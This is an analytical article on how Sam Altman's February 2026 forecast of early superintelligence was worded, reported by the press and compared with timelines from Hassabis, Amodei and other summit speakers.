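# How Sam Altman's superintelligence forecast at the India AI Impact Summit 2026 was received

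## What Altman said in New Delhi

The Indian government held the India AI Impact Summit 2026, an international conference on artificial intelligence (AI), at the Bharat Mandapam convention centre in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. It was the fourth in a series of global AI summits and the first in the Global South. Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened the trade exhibition on the first day, according to India's Press Information Bureau, and the summit itself on 19 February. At least 20 heads of state and government came, according to the NBC News report *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026), but attendees noticed fewer of the top officials and executives who make policy than at earlier summits.

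The summit series began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The later hosts, South Korea, France and India, gradually moved its focus from the dangers of AI towards investment and everyday use. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) described Delhi as a "decisive shift" towards spreading the technology's benefits, and Fortune (2026) reported a surge of AI investment in India coinciding with the summit.

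Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave his keynote on 19 February in a fifteen-minute slot. Much of the speech was about India, jobs and who should hold power over AI. Near the start, he forecast that early versions of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them.

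ChatGPT and its main rivals, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are built on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that developers train mainly to predict text. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do about everything a human mind can do, but nearly every speaker who uses the term sets the threshold differently. Superintelligence is more advanced than AGI and means AI that is better than the best humans at most intellectual work. No LLM on sale in February 2026 met that definition, and Altman did not suggest that one did.

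### The wording of the forecast

The fullest record of the speech is a machine-made transcript, Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026). Speech-recognition software garbled parts of it. Altman appears to announce twice in the opening lines that he is "here", and some sentences in a passage on safety make little sense. *India's leadership in Sovereign AI great to watch* (2026), which the Indian news agency ANI published within half an hour of the end of the speech, is a good check on the forecast because it has both sentences in the same words as the transcript. ANI did not carry the qualifications that followed, but Outlook Business did, mostly in paraphrase.

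The first of the two sentences, the superintelligence claim, starts with "on our current trajectory", so Altman's estimate depends on AI continuing to improve at roughly its recent pace. He did not say whether "our" meant OpenAI or the whole industry, or what might slow progress, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, or a training method that stops producing gains.

Altman said "we believe we may be", which presents the forecast as the company's view as well as his own. He attached no probability to "may", so a listener could fairly take it to mean a one-in-ten chance or a better-than-even one. "Only a couple of years", counted from the day of the speech, points to about February 2028. But people use the phrase loosely, and few would call the forecast wrong if what he predicted arrived that autumn.

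Altman applied that timeline to "early versions of true superintelligence". The word "true" implies a strict standard, but "early versions" loosens it, since an early version of a technology is normally recognisable as that technology but worse than later ones. He did not say how much worse an early superintelligence could be and still count as superintelligence.

The data-centre claim has a firmer date, the end of 2028, which was a little over 34 months away, but it also has more conditions. Altman introduced it with "if we are right", which most naturally refers to the previous sentence, and said that the capacity "could reside" in data centres rather than that it will. The claim therefore depends on his earlier one that, if AI stays on its trajectory, superintelligence may begin to appear around 2028. If that is right, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres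 than outside them by the end of that year.

Altman's two sentences are more useful when read in the ordinary way than when taken literally. A chief executive who names a year before an audience of governments is telling them that the chance is large enough to plan for. Taken literally, the sentences say only what "may" or "could" happen, so they would not be false even if, in January 2029, people still did most of the world's thinking and no AI system outdid the best scientists. On that reading they fit every outcome and so carry no information. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’* (Morris, 2024) reported his earlier forecast, from September 2024, which gave a much more distant date.

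Altman linked the two claims, but either could come true without the other. The superintelligence claim is about how able the best system is, while the data-centre claim compares how much thinking all the machines can do together with how much all the people can. Millions of copies of an LLM no cleverer than a competent office worker, running day and night, might exceed human capacity by some measures even if none of them were superintelligent. Conversely, the first superintelligence might need so much compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models) that only a few copies could run at once, and they would add little to the machines' total capacity.

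"Intellectual capacity" has no agreed unit, and Altman didn't propose one, so any measurement of it depends on whether one counts tasks, hours of skilled work or something else.

He then said the forecast was "an extraordinary statement to make, and of course we could be wrong", but that it "really bears serious consideration". In context this was a request to prepare, which needs less support than a prediction does. Someone who put the chance of superintelligence by 2028 at 10% could reject the prediction and still agree that governments ought to think about it.

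### What he meant by superintelligence

Altman explained the term by example, saying that a superintelligence, "at some point on its development curve", would be able to run a major company better "than any executive, certainly me", or do "better research than our best scientists". *Sam Altman says not even the CEO’s job is safe from AI* (Angelo, 2026), an article in the American magazine Fortune, quotes the part about executives in nearly the same words, so the machine transcript is not the only source for the definition.

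Altman's phrase about the development curve separates what a superintelligence could eventually do from when early versions might come. He said it could outperform any executive at some stage of its development, but he did not say the early versions would already have reached that stage. On the plain wording, OpenAI could announce an early superintelligence in 2028 that nobody would trust to run a firm, and a system better than any executive could follow in 2030 or 2035 without contradicting him. A listener who combines the two statements would hear a forecast that AI will outperform every chief executive by about 2028, which Altman did not make.

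Altman also joined his two examples, running a company and doing research, with "or", though they are very different jobs. A system might produce better mathematics than any living mathematician but be hopeless at settling a dispute between two departments. It is unclear from the speech whether that system would count as superintelligent. The examples illustrate the idea, but two people could apply them to the same machine and disagree.

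The host introduced Altman as a man who had brought AGI out of science fiction and into boardrooms and parliaments, but Altman didn't use the term in his 15-minute keynote. He left open whether he thought AGI had already arrived, would come before superintelligence, or no longer mattered as a milestone. He answered that question the next day.

### The evidence he gave

Altman offered little support for a claim he himself called extraordinary. He said that since his last visit to India, "a little over a year ago", AI had gone from struggling with "high school level math" to doing research-level mathematics and deriving "novel results in theoretical physics". He named no model, theorem or paper. The other figures in that part of the speech, more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in India and the rapid growth there of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, show how widely people use AI but have no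 direct bearing on how far it is from superintelligence.

Progress in mathematics is relevant to Altman's forecast, especially to the research half of his definition. If systems went from schoolwork to original results in about a year, it is reasonable to ask what they could do after another two. Running a company is a much bigger step. Others can check whether a proof is right, but a chief executive's decisions may take years to judge, and Altman offered no evidence about work of that kind.

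The pace of past progress is also less certain than the keynote suggests. At another event in Delhi the same day, Altman gave a timeline that was a year longer, according to *India to become OpenAI's biggest market soon*, a report by IANS, a second Indian news agency. He said AI could barely solve school-level problems two years earlier, had become good at them about a year earlier, and had reached research mathematics "as recently as last week". Both versions describe very fast progress, but the forecast is an extrapolation from "our current trajectory", so it matters somewhat whether AI took one year or two to go from struggling with school problems to doing research.

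### What he drew from it

Altman used the forecast to introduce three beliefs that he said guided OpenAI as it prepared for "this possibility". The first was that wide access to AI is "the only fair and safe path forward". He said that if one company or country held the technology alone, the result could be "ruin". Some people, he said, would accept "effective totalitarianism in exchange for a cure for cancer", but he thought this trade was wrong and unnecessary. He granted that some things will go wrong if control is spread, but preferred that to the risk of having "one thing go mega wrong", by which he meant totalitarian control that nobody could undo. He also thought people would probably need superintelligence to help work out how to share it fairly. If so, they could not settle this until superintelligence already existed.

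His second belief was in resilience as a safety strategy. AI companies would still have to solve alignment, the technical problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, but he argued that safe systems from careful companies would not be enough. In his example from biology, very capable models will be openly available and someone could use them to create a new pathogen, so the defence has to come from society as a whole rather than from any one company's product.

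The third belief was that AI's future will not unfold "exactly like anyone predicts", presumably including the prediction he had made a minute or two earlier. He listed things that nobody yet knows how to think about, including a superintelligence aligned with a dictator, new kinds of war between countries that use AI, and new social contracts. He therefore argued for releasing models gradually, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, so that people have time to use and understand each new level of ability and decide what to do next. He said this had worked "surprisingly well so far".

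Gradual release is hard to reconcile with the forecast. It requires time between one level and the next, and if superintelligence may be two years off, there is time for only a limited number of rounds of release, public debate and lawmaking. Altman came closest to addressing this when he called for international coordination and for regulation, which he said the world needs "urgently". He said the world "may need something like the IAEA" for AI, referring to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Above all, he wanted such a body to be able to respond quickly when circumstances change. He did not say who would set it up, what it would inspect or whether it could order a company to stop, and these omissions influenced how officials and campaigners received the idea.

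He was more hopeful about the economy. He said AI and robots would make many goods much cheaper. Although "it'll be very hard to outwork a GPU in many ways" (GPUs are the chips that run most AI models), he said people would find new things to do, as they had after earlier technologies.

### What he said elsewhere that week

Altman made several other appearances in Delhi. In an interview with the television channel CNBC-TV18, the remarks that Rogelberg (2026) reported were about companies that blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. The IANS report of 19 February does cover the data-centre claim. It paraphrased Altman as saying that a massive amount of intellectual capacity is now concentrated in data centres and that the gap between machine intelligence and human-only effort will keep widening. This version omits the year 2028 and puts the data-centre claim in the present tense.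 If Altman really said this, he had turned a conditional forecast into a statement about today. More probably the reporter compressed it, since the sentence is not in quotation marks and Altman had given the dated version from the summit stage that same day.

The interview that added most took place on 20 February at Express Adda, a public conversation series run by the newspaper The Indian Express. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* quotes him, with time stamps from the video, calling AGI "pretty close" and superintelligence "not that far off". A couple of minutes earlier he had said, "It's going to be a faster takeoff than I originally thought". Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He found the prospect of a faster takeoff "stressful and anxiety-inducing".

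In *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026), an unofficial summary of the conversation by Stellar Moments, Altman corrects the host, saying that he had put superintelligence a few years away and that AGI was nearer. According to the summary, he thought AGI was near because systems could already do new research, build complex software and act as doctors or lawyers, and people had got used to it. That is a fairly relaxed standard for AGI. The summary is weak evidence for his exact words, but the order it gives agrees with the remarks that The Decoder quoted.

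In the keynote, Altman had extrapolated from past progress. At Express Adda he also gave a reason to expect progress to accelerate, saying that the tools OpenAI was using internally were speeding up its own development work. The Decoder connected this with the company's recent statement that a new coding model, Codex 5.3, had helped to develop itself. The process of AI helping to build its own more capable successors is called recursive self-improvement. Outsiders had little means of checking how much time OpenAI's tools were saving.

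OpenAI had already set target dates for that process. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026) reports them alongside the Delhi remarks, with an intern-level AI research assistant due by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The second date is 25 months after the keynote, very close to "a couple of years". Altman did not mention either target in the speech, so the match may be a coincidence, but they are the closest thing to a schedule for the superintelligence claim. According to Stellar Moments, he told the Express Adda audience that society has more inertia than people in the AI industry tend to assume, and that change would come more slowly than they predict, even if it would eventually be huge.

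## How the press reported the forecast

Most people who learned of the forecast did so from news reports rather than from the keynote itself. The reports differed in how much of the forecast they included and what they added to it.

The table below compares fifteen English-language reports of the keynote, found through web searches, with the transcript published by Digital Watch. All fifteen are free to read in full. They are not a representative sample, and twelve are from Indian outlets, several of them small technology titles. Seven are dated 19 or 20 February. The other eight are undated and may have appeared a little later.

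### What the reports led with

Most Indian news outlets led with India. ANI led with Altman's praise for the country's progress in sovereign AI (AI that a country builds and controls itself), and Rediff's *OpenAI CEO hails India's 'incredible' AI growth* (2026) took a similar line. Goreja (2026) wrote *India well positioned to lead, shape future of AI* for the daily Business Standard little more than an hour after the speech. Goreja mentioned superintelligence only after India's prospects, ChatGPT's Indian users and Codex, and left out the data-centre claim. Of the fifteen reports, ten gave the figure of 100 million weekly users in India and twelve included the data-centre claim.

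Business and technology publications were more likely to lead on the forecast. Outlook Business put the data-centre claim in its headline. Dataquest's *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028* (Deepali, 2026), Business Today's *OpenAI Chief Says Superintelligence Could Arrive By 2028, Urges Democratic AI Future* (2026) and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* all led on superintelligence. The MIT Sloan article was also the only one of the fifteen to mention OpenAI's funding round. Manisha Sharma's *By 2028, Intelligence May Shift to Data Centres*, also in Dataquest, and Harsh Sharma's *AI Impact Summit 2026*, in PCQuest, discussed intelligence moving into data centres. The technology site CIOL opened with a "near-term path to artificial general intelligence", a term Altman had not used in the speech.

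Angelo, in Fortune, led with the threat to chief executives' jobs, and The Core's *Superintelligence To Diffusion Gap* (2026) led with productivity. Voice&Data, an Indian telecoms magazine, led with the balance of global power, and Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) led with the call for a global regulator.

The French news agency AFP also led with regulation. Its story, *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026), reports that the technology was improving fast and that Altman wanted something like the IAEA to coordinate it, but never mentions superintelligence or 2028. A South African newspaper ran the story, as did Arab News, under the título *OpenAI’s Altman says world ‘urgently’ needs AI regulation* (2026). RTHK's *ChatGPT head calls for urgent AI regulation* (2026) in Hong Kong and Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI's Altman tells leaders regulation 'urgently'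 needed* (2026) in Turkey led with the same angle. In the speech, Altman used "urgently" while conceding that his argument for decentralised power didn't mean the world could do without safeguards. AFP quoted him accurately, but its headline made the concession sound like his main point.

| Report | Leads with | Timing given for superintelligence | Keeps "we could be wrong"? | Calls it AGI? | Outside voice? |
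|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANI | India's sovereign AI | A couple of years | No, only a later line about wrong guesses | No | No |
| Rediff | India's AI growth | A couple of years | No | No | No |
| Goreja | India's position | A couple of years | No | No | No |
| Outlook Business | Data-centre claim | A couple of years | In paraphrase | No | No |
| Outlook India | Global regulator | A couple of years | No, only a later line about wrong guesses | No | No |
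| Deepali | Superintelligence | By 2028 | Yes | No | No |
| Manisha Sharma | Data-centre claim | Within two years | Yes | No | No |
| Harsh Sharma | 2028 "intelligence shift" | By 2028 | In paraphrase | No | No |
| CIOL | Path to AGI | Within two years, "potentially by 2028" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Voice&Data | Global power | Within two years | In paraphrase | No | No |
| Business Today | Superintelligence | By 2028 | In paraphrase | No | No |
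| The Core | Productivity | A few years | No | No | Yes, on adoption |
| MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East | Superintelligence | A couple of years | No, only a later line about wrong guesses | No | No |
| Angelo | Chief executives' jobs | A couple of years | No | No | Yes, on jobs |
| AFP | Regulation | None | Forecast absent | No | No |

### Where the wording changed

Altman gave the year 2028 only for the data-centre claim. Four of the reports applied it to superintelligence: those by Deepali, Harsh Sharma, CIOL and Business Today. Business Today wrote "by 2028" in its headline but only "within the next few years" in the text below.

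This is a fairly small error, since "a couple of years" from February 2026 is early 2028. But it merges two claims and gives the superintelligence claim a more precise deadline than Altman did. Harsh Sharma went further by dropping "early versions" and writing in the summary under the headline that superintelligence itself "could arrive by 2028". Sharma then opens the article by calling superintelligence "no longer a distant theory".

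Booth (2026), in *AI hit*, a report for The Guardian, brought the date forward. India will celebrate 80 years of independence in August 2027, and Booth wrote that early superintelligence could emerge "at about that same moment". That is eighteen months after the speech, slightly less than a couple of years. The coincidence works well as an introduction to the question of whether India would become a vassal state again by importing its AI, but Altman never named that date.

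Angelo quoted both claims almost exactly but changed their meaning. Altman had put no date on his remark about AI outperforming executives, but Angelo quoted it first, added that "that reality is not far off", and used the two-year estimate to support it. According to the headline, AI would do a chief executive's work better "soon". This is the most serious distortion in these reports because it turns a vague forecast about early systems into a very demanding forecast with a short deadline. Angelo also used "will" to paraphrase the data-centre claim, where Altman had said "could", and wrote of machines "surpassing the intelligence of most humans", which turns a claim about total capacity into one about how clever the machines are.

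Some reports altered Altman's words. Manisha Sharma kept his meaning but quoted him as saying "If our predictions hold", where the transcript, ANI, Angelo and The Core all have "If we are right". TIME quoted "early versions of true superintelligence" as "early forms of superintelligence", dropping the word "true". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East said he cited World Bank estimates of jobs at risk, which do not appear in the transcript. It also presented his refusal to "accept that trade-off" as being about the centralisation of data and compute, when in the speech he was refusing to accept totalitarianism in exchange for a cancer cure.

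The transcript is machine-generated, so a report that differs from it may be more accurate. One of the garbled sentences on safety begins "No AI lives in a world". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East has "No AI lab", which is almost certainly what Altman said, and CIOL paraphrased him as saying that no single lab can guarantee a good outcome.

Several Indian technology publications seem to have worked from shared copy. CIOL and both Dataquest pieces join two of Altman's sentences into the same quotation, "We could be wrong, but it bears serious consideration". Manisha Sharma and Voice&Data both report him as saying that people keep an advantage in empathy, judgement and social connection, though he said only that people care more about other people than about machines. Their two articles also end with nearly the same sentence. Agreement among these publications therefore adds little evidence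 about what he said, and counting them separately overstates how many newsrooms reported the forecast independently.

The same titles did better at reporting Altman's caveat. Seven of the fifteen reports kept "we could be wrong" in some form, and five of those were CIOL, Voice&Data, PCQuest and the two in Dataquest. ANI, which was the most exact about the two claims, stopped quoting just before Altman called them extraordinary. It did quote his later remark that "sometimes our best guesses are wrong", but he was talking about AI in general, and few readers would connect the remark with the forecast. Angelo, Goreja, Rediff and The Core kept neither line. They still used "may" or "could", but didn't report that Altman had volunteered that he might be mistaken.

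### Superintelligence reported as AGI

Of the fifteen, only CIOL described the forecast as being about AGI. Outside that group, Esther (2026) put both AGI and superintelligence in a headline on 20 February, *The Global Governance of AGI and the Tipping Point of Superintelligence*. The terms were still being confused in late May, when the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that Altman believed AGI could come "as early as 2028", and that he had told the summit AI could reach "superintelligence" or "true AGI-level capabilities" within two years.

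Giving 2028 as Altman's date for AGI makes him sound more cautious than he was. His 2028 forecast was for superintelligence, and at Express Adda he had said AGI would come first. NDTV defined AGI as AI that matches or surpasses people at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a lower standard than his for superintelligence. The article then compared his date with those of other executives, as though they were all predicting the same thing.

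### What the reports left out

None of the fifteen reports quotes anyone on whether the forecast was sound. Angelo came closest to checking it, citing a 2025 Thomson Reuters analysis that found some productivity gains from AI at professional firms but no mass layoffs. Those findings concern the effects of existing systems on jobs and are compatible with either belief or scepticism about superintelligence. The other executives in Angelo's article, including Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman, also talked about jobs.

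The Core covered Altman alongside two other speakers, Vishal Sikka, founder of the software company Vianai, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. Sikka described a developer who, working alone, had used AI to rebuild a large public service in 14 days, work that had previously taken 15 people nine months. Amodei said that AI's abilities take time to spread through the economy, and that its impact could grow a good deal even if the technology stopped improving. Both remarks are relevant to how useful AI already is, but neither man was responding to Altman, though The Core wrote of a "shared narrative".

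None of the fifteen mentioned that Altman had said in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Manisha Sharma called the new forecast one of his strongest yet but didn't say what the earlier ones were. RTHK and Hürriyet Daily News did, however, report that Altman had warned against overly tight regulation a year earlier.

Press reports usually told the public that OpenAI's chief executive thought superintelligence might be about two years away. The coverage doesn't show how many readers believed him. Reporters who repeat a forecast without comment may find it convincing, or may be short of time.

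### The remarks that drew more attention

The large international outlets gave the forecast little space in their general reports on the summit. TIME gave it one sentence. Kapoor's *India AI summit* (2026), for the German broadcaster DW, only listed Altman among those present. AP's *Modi pitches India as an artificial intelligence hub at the AI summit* (2026) led with the prime minister. The NBC News report *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* did not mention the forecast. It covered investment, queues and a Chinese robot dog that an Indian university had passed off as its own.

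Fortune published Angelo's article on 19 February, but its two reports at the end of the summit, both by Nolan (2026), did not mention the forecast. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* covered the diplomacy and more than $200 billion of expected investment without naming Altman. *Inside India’s AI Impact Summit* reported that Altman refused to hold hands with Amodei.

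That moment came when Modi had 13 technology leaders link hands and raise them on stage. Altman and Amodei, whose companies are fierce rivals, stood next to each other but did not join hands. Reuters (*Modi's AI unity pose turns awkward for Altman and Amodei*, 2026), Bloomberg (*Altman-Amodei Hand-Holding Snub Goes Viral at India AI Event*, 2026) and Newsday (2026) each ran a separate story about it. Fortune published Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei refused to hold hands* (2026) about two hours after Angelo's article on the keynote.

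Altman made his other widely reported remark at Express Adda on 20 February. Asked about the electricity that AI uses, he called the concern fair but said that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", including about 20 years of food. He argued that the fair comparison was between the energy a trained model uses to answer a question and the energy a person uses, and that AI had "probably" already caught up on that measure. This was a rare attempt by Altman to compare human and machine thinking using something measurable, which he had not done in the data-centre claim. However, the comparison concerns the energy used per answer rather than the total amount of thinking.

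TechSpot showed that a clip of the remark was circulating on X by 21 February, and Business Today (2026) reported it the next day. The American Bazaar found people online calling the comparison "dystopian". *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026), in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reported criticism from industry leaders and sustainability advocates.

The press also scrutinised Altman's remarks on energy, but not his forecast. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*, pointed out that Altman's published figure of 0.34 watt-hours per ChatGPT query dated from before the release of GPT-5. Altman had also said that data centres running ChatGPT had largely stopped using evaporative cooling, which uses a lot of water. Quiroz-Gutierrez countered with an industry estimate that 56% of data centres worldwide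 still use it.

Judging by headlines, which are a poor measure of readership, the snub and the energy remark probably drew more reaction outside India than the forecast did. Anyone could have an opinion about two men not holding hands, or about comparing a child's upbringing to the training of a chatbot. The forecast for 2028 was also harder for reporters to check than the figures on cooling, which they could look up the same afternoon.

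## What other speakers predicted at the summit

The reporters who covered the keynote did not ask anyone whether Altman's timeline was reasonable. But the heads of two rival laboratories, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, gave their own estimates at the summit on the same day, and Altman's date was the earliest that any leading speaker gave. The comparison is limited, though, because the three men were predicting different things and one of them put no number on his prediction.

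### The predictions

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) collects remarks by fifteen business leaders. Only two of them, Altman and Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, said when AI might reach a particular level. The rest talked mostly about investment, access, jobs and trust. The organisers had planned more than 500 sessions and 3,000 speakers, so someone less prominent may well have predicted superintelligence sooner than Altman did. Any ranking of his timeline against other speakers' forecasts can cover only the prominent speeches.

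| Speaker and date | What he predicted | Timing in his words | Date this implies | Standard he set | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, 17 or 18 February | AGI | "in the next five to eight years" | 2031 to 2034 | No "jaggedness" | "maybe" |
| Hassabis, 19 February | AGI | "within the next five years" | Early 2031 at the latest | None in the speech | "maybe" |
| Amodei, 19 February | AI that surpasses people's cognitive abilities | "only a small number of years" | None | Better than most people at most things | None |
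| Altman, 19 February | Early versions of superintelligence | "only a couple of years away" | About early 2028 | Eventually better than any executive or the best scientists | "may"; "we could be wrong" |
| Altman, 19 February | More intellectual capacity inside data centres than outside | "by the end of 2028" | End of 2028 | No unit of measurement | "if we are right"; "could" |

Hassabis gave two different timelines for AGI within about two days. Business Today (2026) quotes him as saying on Tuesday 17 February that AGI was on the horizon, "maybe in the next five to eight years". IANS's *AGI on the horizon, AI a huge opportunity for India's youth* (2026) gives the same estimate but dates it to Wednesday. In his keynote on Thursday 19 February, he said "maybe within the next five years", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Demis Hassabis* (2026).

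Counted from February 2026, "five to eight years" runs from 2031 to 2034, while "within the next five years" ends in 2031. Hassabis probably didn't mean to change his forecast that much overnight. On both occasions he used nearly the same sentence, about a "threshold moment" with AGI "on the horizon", so it seems likelier that he had a stock line and rounded it differently. Business Today added a third version by paraphrasing him as saying that AGI could arrive by the end of the decade, which is earlier than any date in the range it quoted.

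Hassabis set a high standard for AGI. He said that a true general intelligence "shouldn't have that kind of jaggedness", meaning winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and then getting elementary maths wrong (Mathrubhumi, *Hassabis cited opportunities for AI to advance science, medicine, drug discovery*, 2026).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in his keynote that there were "only a small number of years" before AI models surpass "the cognitive capabilities of most humans for most things", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026). He said that AI had been improving exponentially for ten years, in "a sort of Moore's law for intelligence", and that the world was "well advanced on that curve". (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) He did not use the term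 AGI in the keynote, which lasted just over five minutes and was largely about India.

Amodei didn't say whether a small number of years meant two or five. He didn't use "may" or "maybe", as Altman and Hassabis did, so his prediction was the most confident of the three. Its vague timing also made it the hardest to prove wrong.

Amodei also said that AI was "increasingly close" to what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center", which he defined as a set of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that outperform most people at most tasks and work together faster than people ever could. This definition is more modest than the name, since someone who is better than most people at most tasks is not necessarily a genius. Of everything the other leading speakers said, this phrase comes closest to Altman's data-centre claim, because both are about what large numbers of machines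 could do together, although Amodei compared them with a country and Altman with all of humanity.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also talked about superintelligence in Delhi. He described a "personal superintelligence" that would help people manage their health, projects and daily life, and would be "an extension of you". He gave no date in the remarks quoted by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Meta could sell such a product under that name years before any machine outdid the best scientists, so comparing predictions by the word "superintelligence" alone would be misleading.

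### Whether Altman's timeline was the boldest

On the usual definitions, superintelligence is harder to reach than AGI, so a forecast date for superintelligence is also a latest date for AGI. Altman's forecast implies AGI by about early 2028, and at Express Adda the next day he said AGI was close. Hassabis's latest date for AGI was 2031 in his keynote and 2034 in his earlier remark, three to six years after Altman's. The gap on superintelligence would be wider, but Hassabis gave no date for it. The two timelines don't strictly conflict, because Hassabis's "within the next five years" includes 2028.

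This reasoning only works if both men mean the same things by the terms, and they probably don't. Suppose that in 2028 a laboratory has a system that can prove theorems no living mathematician can but still makes mistakes in simple arithmetic. It could count as an early version of superintelligence on Altman's loose definition, yet be too uneven to count as AGI by Hassabis's standard. Superintelligence, supposedly the harder target, could therefore arrive before AGI, and the two men's forecasts may differ partly because they define the terms differently.

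The confusion also appears outside Delhi. In an episode of the World Economic Forum podcast Radio Davos featuring both Amodei and Hassabis, the host explains AGI as AI that is "smarter than humans at just about everything". That is close to what Altman calls superintelligence. A listener who applied the host's definition to Hassabis's keynote would think he was forecasting something like superintelligence within five years, and that his view was much closer to Altman's than the table suggests.

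Amodei's forecast is harder to compare with Altman's. He set a lower threshold, AI that is better than most people rather than better than the best. If by "a small number of years" he meant two or more, Altman's forecast was bolder. If he meant one, he was predicting something easier but sooner, and it isn't obvious which forecast was bolder.

It is doubtful that Altman's timeline was also the shortest outside the summit. A month earlier, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Amodei had forecast AI at the level of a Nobel laureate, on a timeline that may have been as short as Altman's. That standard is much closer to Altman's "better research than our best scientists" than to the one Amodei used in Delhi. Altman's timeline therefore ranks as the shortest only among the dated predictions in the main summit speeches, and that may be partly because Amodei used vaguer words in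 Delhi than in Davos.

Hassabis expected an upheaval at least as large as the one Altman described, but a few years later. He said in his keynote that AGI would have about ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and would take effect ten times as fast, over roughly ten years instead of a hundred. At a meeting of chief executives with Prime Minister Modi the same day, he multiplied the two figures and spoke of 100 times the impact, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary*. Multiplying them actually gives 100 times the pace of change, while the impact is still ten times as large.

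Hassabis was also more willing than Altman to connect his estimate to the technology of the time. He said general-purpose models were becoming more capable "almost week by week" and named AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as a first example of what AI could do for science. AlphaFold is a real scientific achievement, but it is a specialised tool, so it is weak evidence about when a general system will arrive.

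### Fast progress and slow adoption

Several speakers accepted that AI was improving quickly but doubted that companies and governments could absorb it as fast. Amodei made this point in a conversation with Nandan Nilekani, co-founder and chairman of the Indian technology company Infosys and the architect of Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. Anthropic and Infosys had just announced a partnership, so neither man had much reason to challenge the other.

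The moderator, the lawyer Rahul Matthan, suggested that Amodei had recently retreated from his optimism by saying on a podcast that a country of geniuses might take a long time to change society. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026), Amodei answered that what AI can do and how fast it spreads are separate. He said models were already very good at software engineering and getting better at biomedical research, though "we're not there yet". Big companies still face "frictions" when they adopt anything new, he said, and he thought developing countries face more.

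Slow adoption is compatible with the superintelligence claim, since OpenAI could have an early superintelligence in 2028 while most offices still used chatbots for simple tasks such as editing emails. It matters more for the effects Altman predicted, such as cheaper goods and disrupted jobs. It could also affect the forecast indirectly, because AI companies need revenue or investment to pay for compute, and slow sales may make the "current trajectory" hard to sustain. Amodei did not take the argument that far. Altman said at Express Adda that society has more inertia than the AI industry tends to assume, so the two rivals largely agreed on adoption.

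According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Vishal Sikka* (2026), Vianai founder Vishal Sikka said that a developer who rebuilt a public service in 14 days had achieved a productivity gain of more than 250 times. The arithmetic is about right, but the developer had a finished version to copy, while the original team also had to work out what the service should do. Sikka called the developer a genius and said that not everyone would see such gains.

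Sikka's other example was a distributor of home goods that used Vianai's software to simulate its options after a supplier closed factories in one country. Within days, the distributor decided to leave that country altogether. It told Sikka that this would previously have taken a year and many consultants. The example shows a faster decision, but it is too early to know whether it was a good one.

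Sikka thought there was "a huge gap" between LLMs and the people in companies who might use them. Businesses need answers they can check and trust, and he named hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, as one of the main obstacles. His company, Vianai, sells software that runs on top of language models and is meant to ensure that their output is correct. That gave him a commercial reason to emphasise the gap, but plenty of firms that have tried to use a chatbot for their accounts would recognise it. He wanted India to "leapfrog" today's AI and build a safer and more efficient successor, but gave no date.

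Sikka did give some figures relevant to the data-centre claim. He said that a person runs on about 100 watts, of which the brain and nervous system use perhaps 15 to 20, and that a company near his home in California was building a data centre that would draw 720 megawatts. On those numbers, the data centre would use as much power as 36 to 48 million human brains. Sikka concluded that there were "many zeros still to be removed" from the energy that models consume.

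If machines need that much more power than people to do the same thinking, moving most of the world's intellectual capacity into data centres by the end of 2028 would take either an enormous amount of electricity or far more efficient models. But Sikka did not estimate how much thinking such a data centre could do. If it could match 100 million people, the comparison would favour the machines. The data-centre claim depends on output per watt, and neither Sikka nor Altman gave a figure for that.

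Nilekani was more hopeful that adoption could speed up. He called adoption "both an art and a science" that involves institutions, negotiation and trust as well as technology, and he drew on India's experience of enrolling 1.4 billion people in Aadhaar. He also gave a date for adoption, saying that a coalition that includes Anthropic, Google, the Gates Foundation and the United Nations Development Programme aims to produce 100 "diffusion pathways" by 2030. These are reusable plans for introducing AI in a particular field, covering data, safeguards and institutions as well as software.

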